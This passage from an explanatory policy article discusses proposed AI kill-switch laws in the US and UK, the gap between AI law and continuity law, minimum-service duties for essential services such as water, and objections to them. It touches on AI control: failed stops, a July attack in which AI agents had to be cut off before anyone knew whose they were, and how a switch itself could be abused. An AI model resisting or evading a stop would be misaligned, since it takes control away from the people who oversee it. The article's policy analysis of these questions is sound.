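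The amendment doesn't mention monitoring after the stop, but its tests would partly cover that monitoring if they were as realistic as the disconnection drills described earlier. PauseAI UK also proposed a weaker option, in which the government would publish guidance within 12 months and make binding rules if the guidance wasn't enough. The group campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, but its case for a fallback doesn't depend on that aim.

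### The gap between AI law and continuity law

*The Law of Stop* makes the same argument more generally. AI law can require a company to be able to stop its AI, and continuity law can require it to plan for disruptions, but neither requires it to be able to deliver an essential service without AI. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires business continuity measures such as backups and disaster recovery. A water company could comply with both kinds of law and still plan only to restore its AI from a backup, which would be useless if the AI itself was the problem.

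The article proposes two layers of reforms. The first is meant to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. It includes a duty to maintain a stop mechanism at each place where someone could halt an agent, emergency powers over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. The second layer prepares for a failed stop, and includes a duty to maintain a minimum service without AI, with people able to take manual control.

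A regulator can enforce a minimum-service duty only if the duty is stated in numbers. It could, for example, require a water company to maintain 60% of normal supply and full chlorine dosing for 90 days with every AI system off. The company could run drills to show that it was ready. For the fastest tasks, "manual control" would have to include a simple automatic backup.

*The Law of Stop* also offers some evidence on why stops fail. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and technical for physical harms and AI agents. A law that only gives officials the authority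 to order a stop would therefore help least in cases like the chemical plant.

These figures are rough. They rely on the models' judgments about whether a stop would have been possible, and they may understate how often stops happen, because incidents stopped early may never have been reported as harm.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of a mandatory switch argue that it would burden far more than a few laboratories. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a fair criticism of a duty that covers any "advanced" model. The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids the problem by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A minimum-service duty is harder to limit with such thresholds, because a small water company may depend on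 its AI as much as a large one. Its cost would also recur, because staff have to keep practising.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that a government switch would work in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says companies might also do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". The July attack supports his doubt about emergencies. Hugging Face cut off the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own only days later. Until then, DHS would not have known which company to send an order to. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to establish where an incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to verify that it worked. Officials can prepare contact lists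 and test procedures in advance, but they can't speed up every investigation. The risk of a false baseline is a reason to test switches independently, as California is considering, because a company whose switch doesn't work in practice would fail the test.

Attackers might also use a switch to turn off a service that many people need. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the bill would not give DHS direct access to developers' servers, so an intruder at DHS could not shut down a model from there. But an attacker could still forge an order or break into the developer's own controls. Developers can reduce the risk by confirming orders through a second channel and requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown. Neither measure protects a customer from a hostile supplier. The British MP Chi Onwurah raised a similar concern in Parliament about kill switches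 in Chinese technology. A fallback limits the harm in all these cases because it works no matter who turned off the AI.

A false alarm can do damage too. *The Law of Stop* notes that pressing even an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. But people may also fail to use a switch when they need to. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Making a switch harder to use would reduce false alarms but make this kind of failure more likely. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires orders to be proportionate, to limit the harm of each stop. DHS could begin by slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities. The British amendment would limit the harm further by keeping a basic service running.

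President Trump opposes any new rules. He argues that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that further guardrails could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). The June order shows that the government can use existing powers to stop a model within hours. It also shows the limits of those powers, since an order about foreign nationals cut off every user, and no published rules governed the model's return.

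Moran, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", but that people must remain able to control it. Shutdown orders could still cause delays for American companies that their Chinese competitors might avoid. That concern hardly applies to a minimum-service duty, which would require a water company to keep its pumps running without AI but would not prevent anyone from building a better model.
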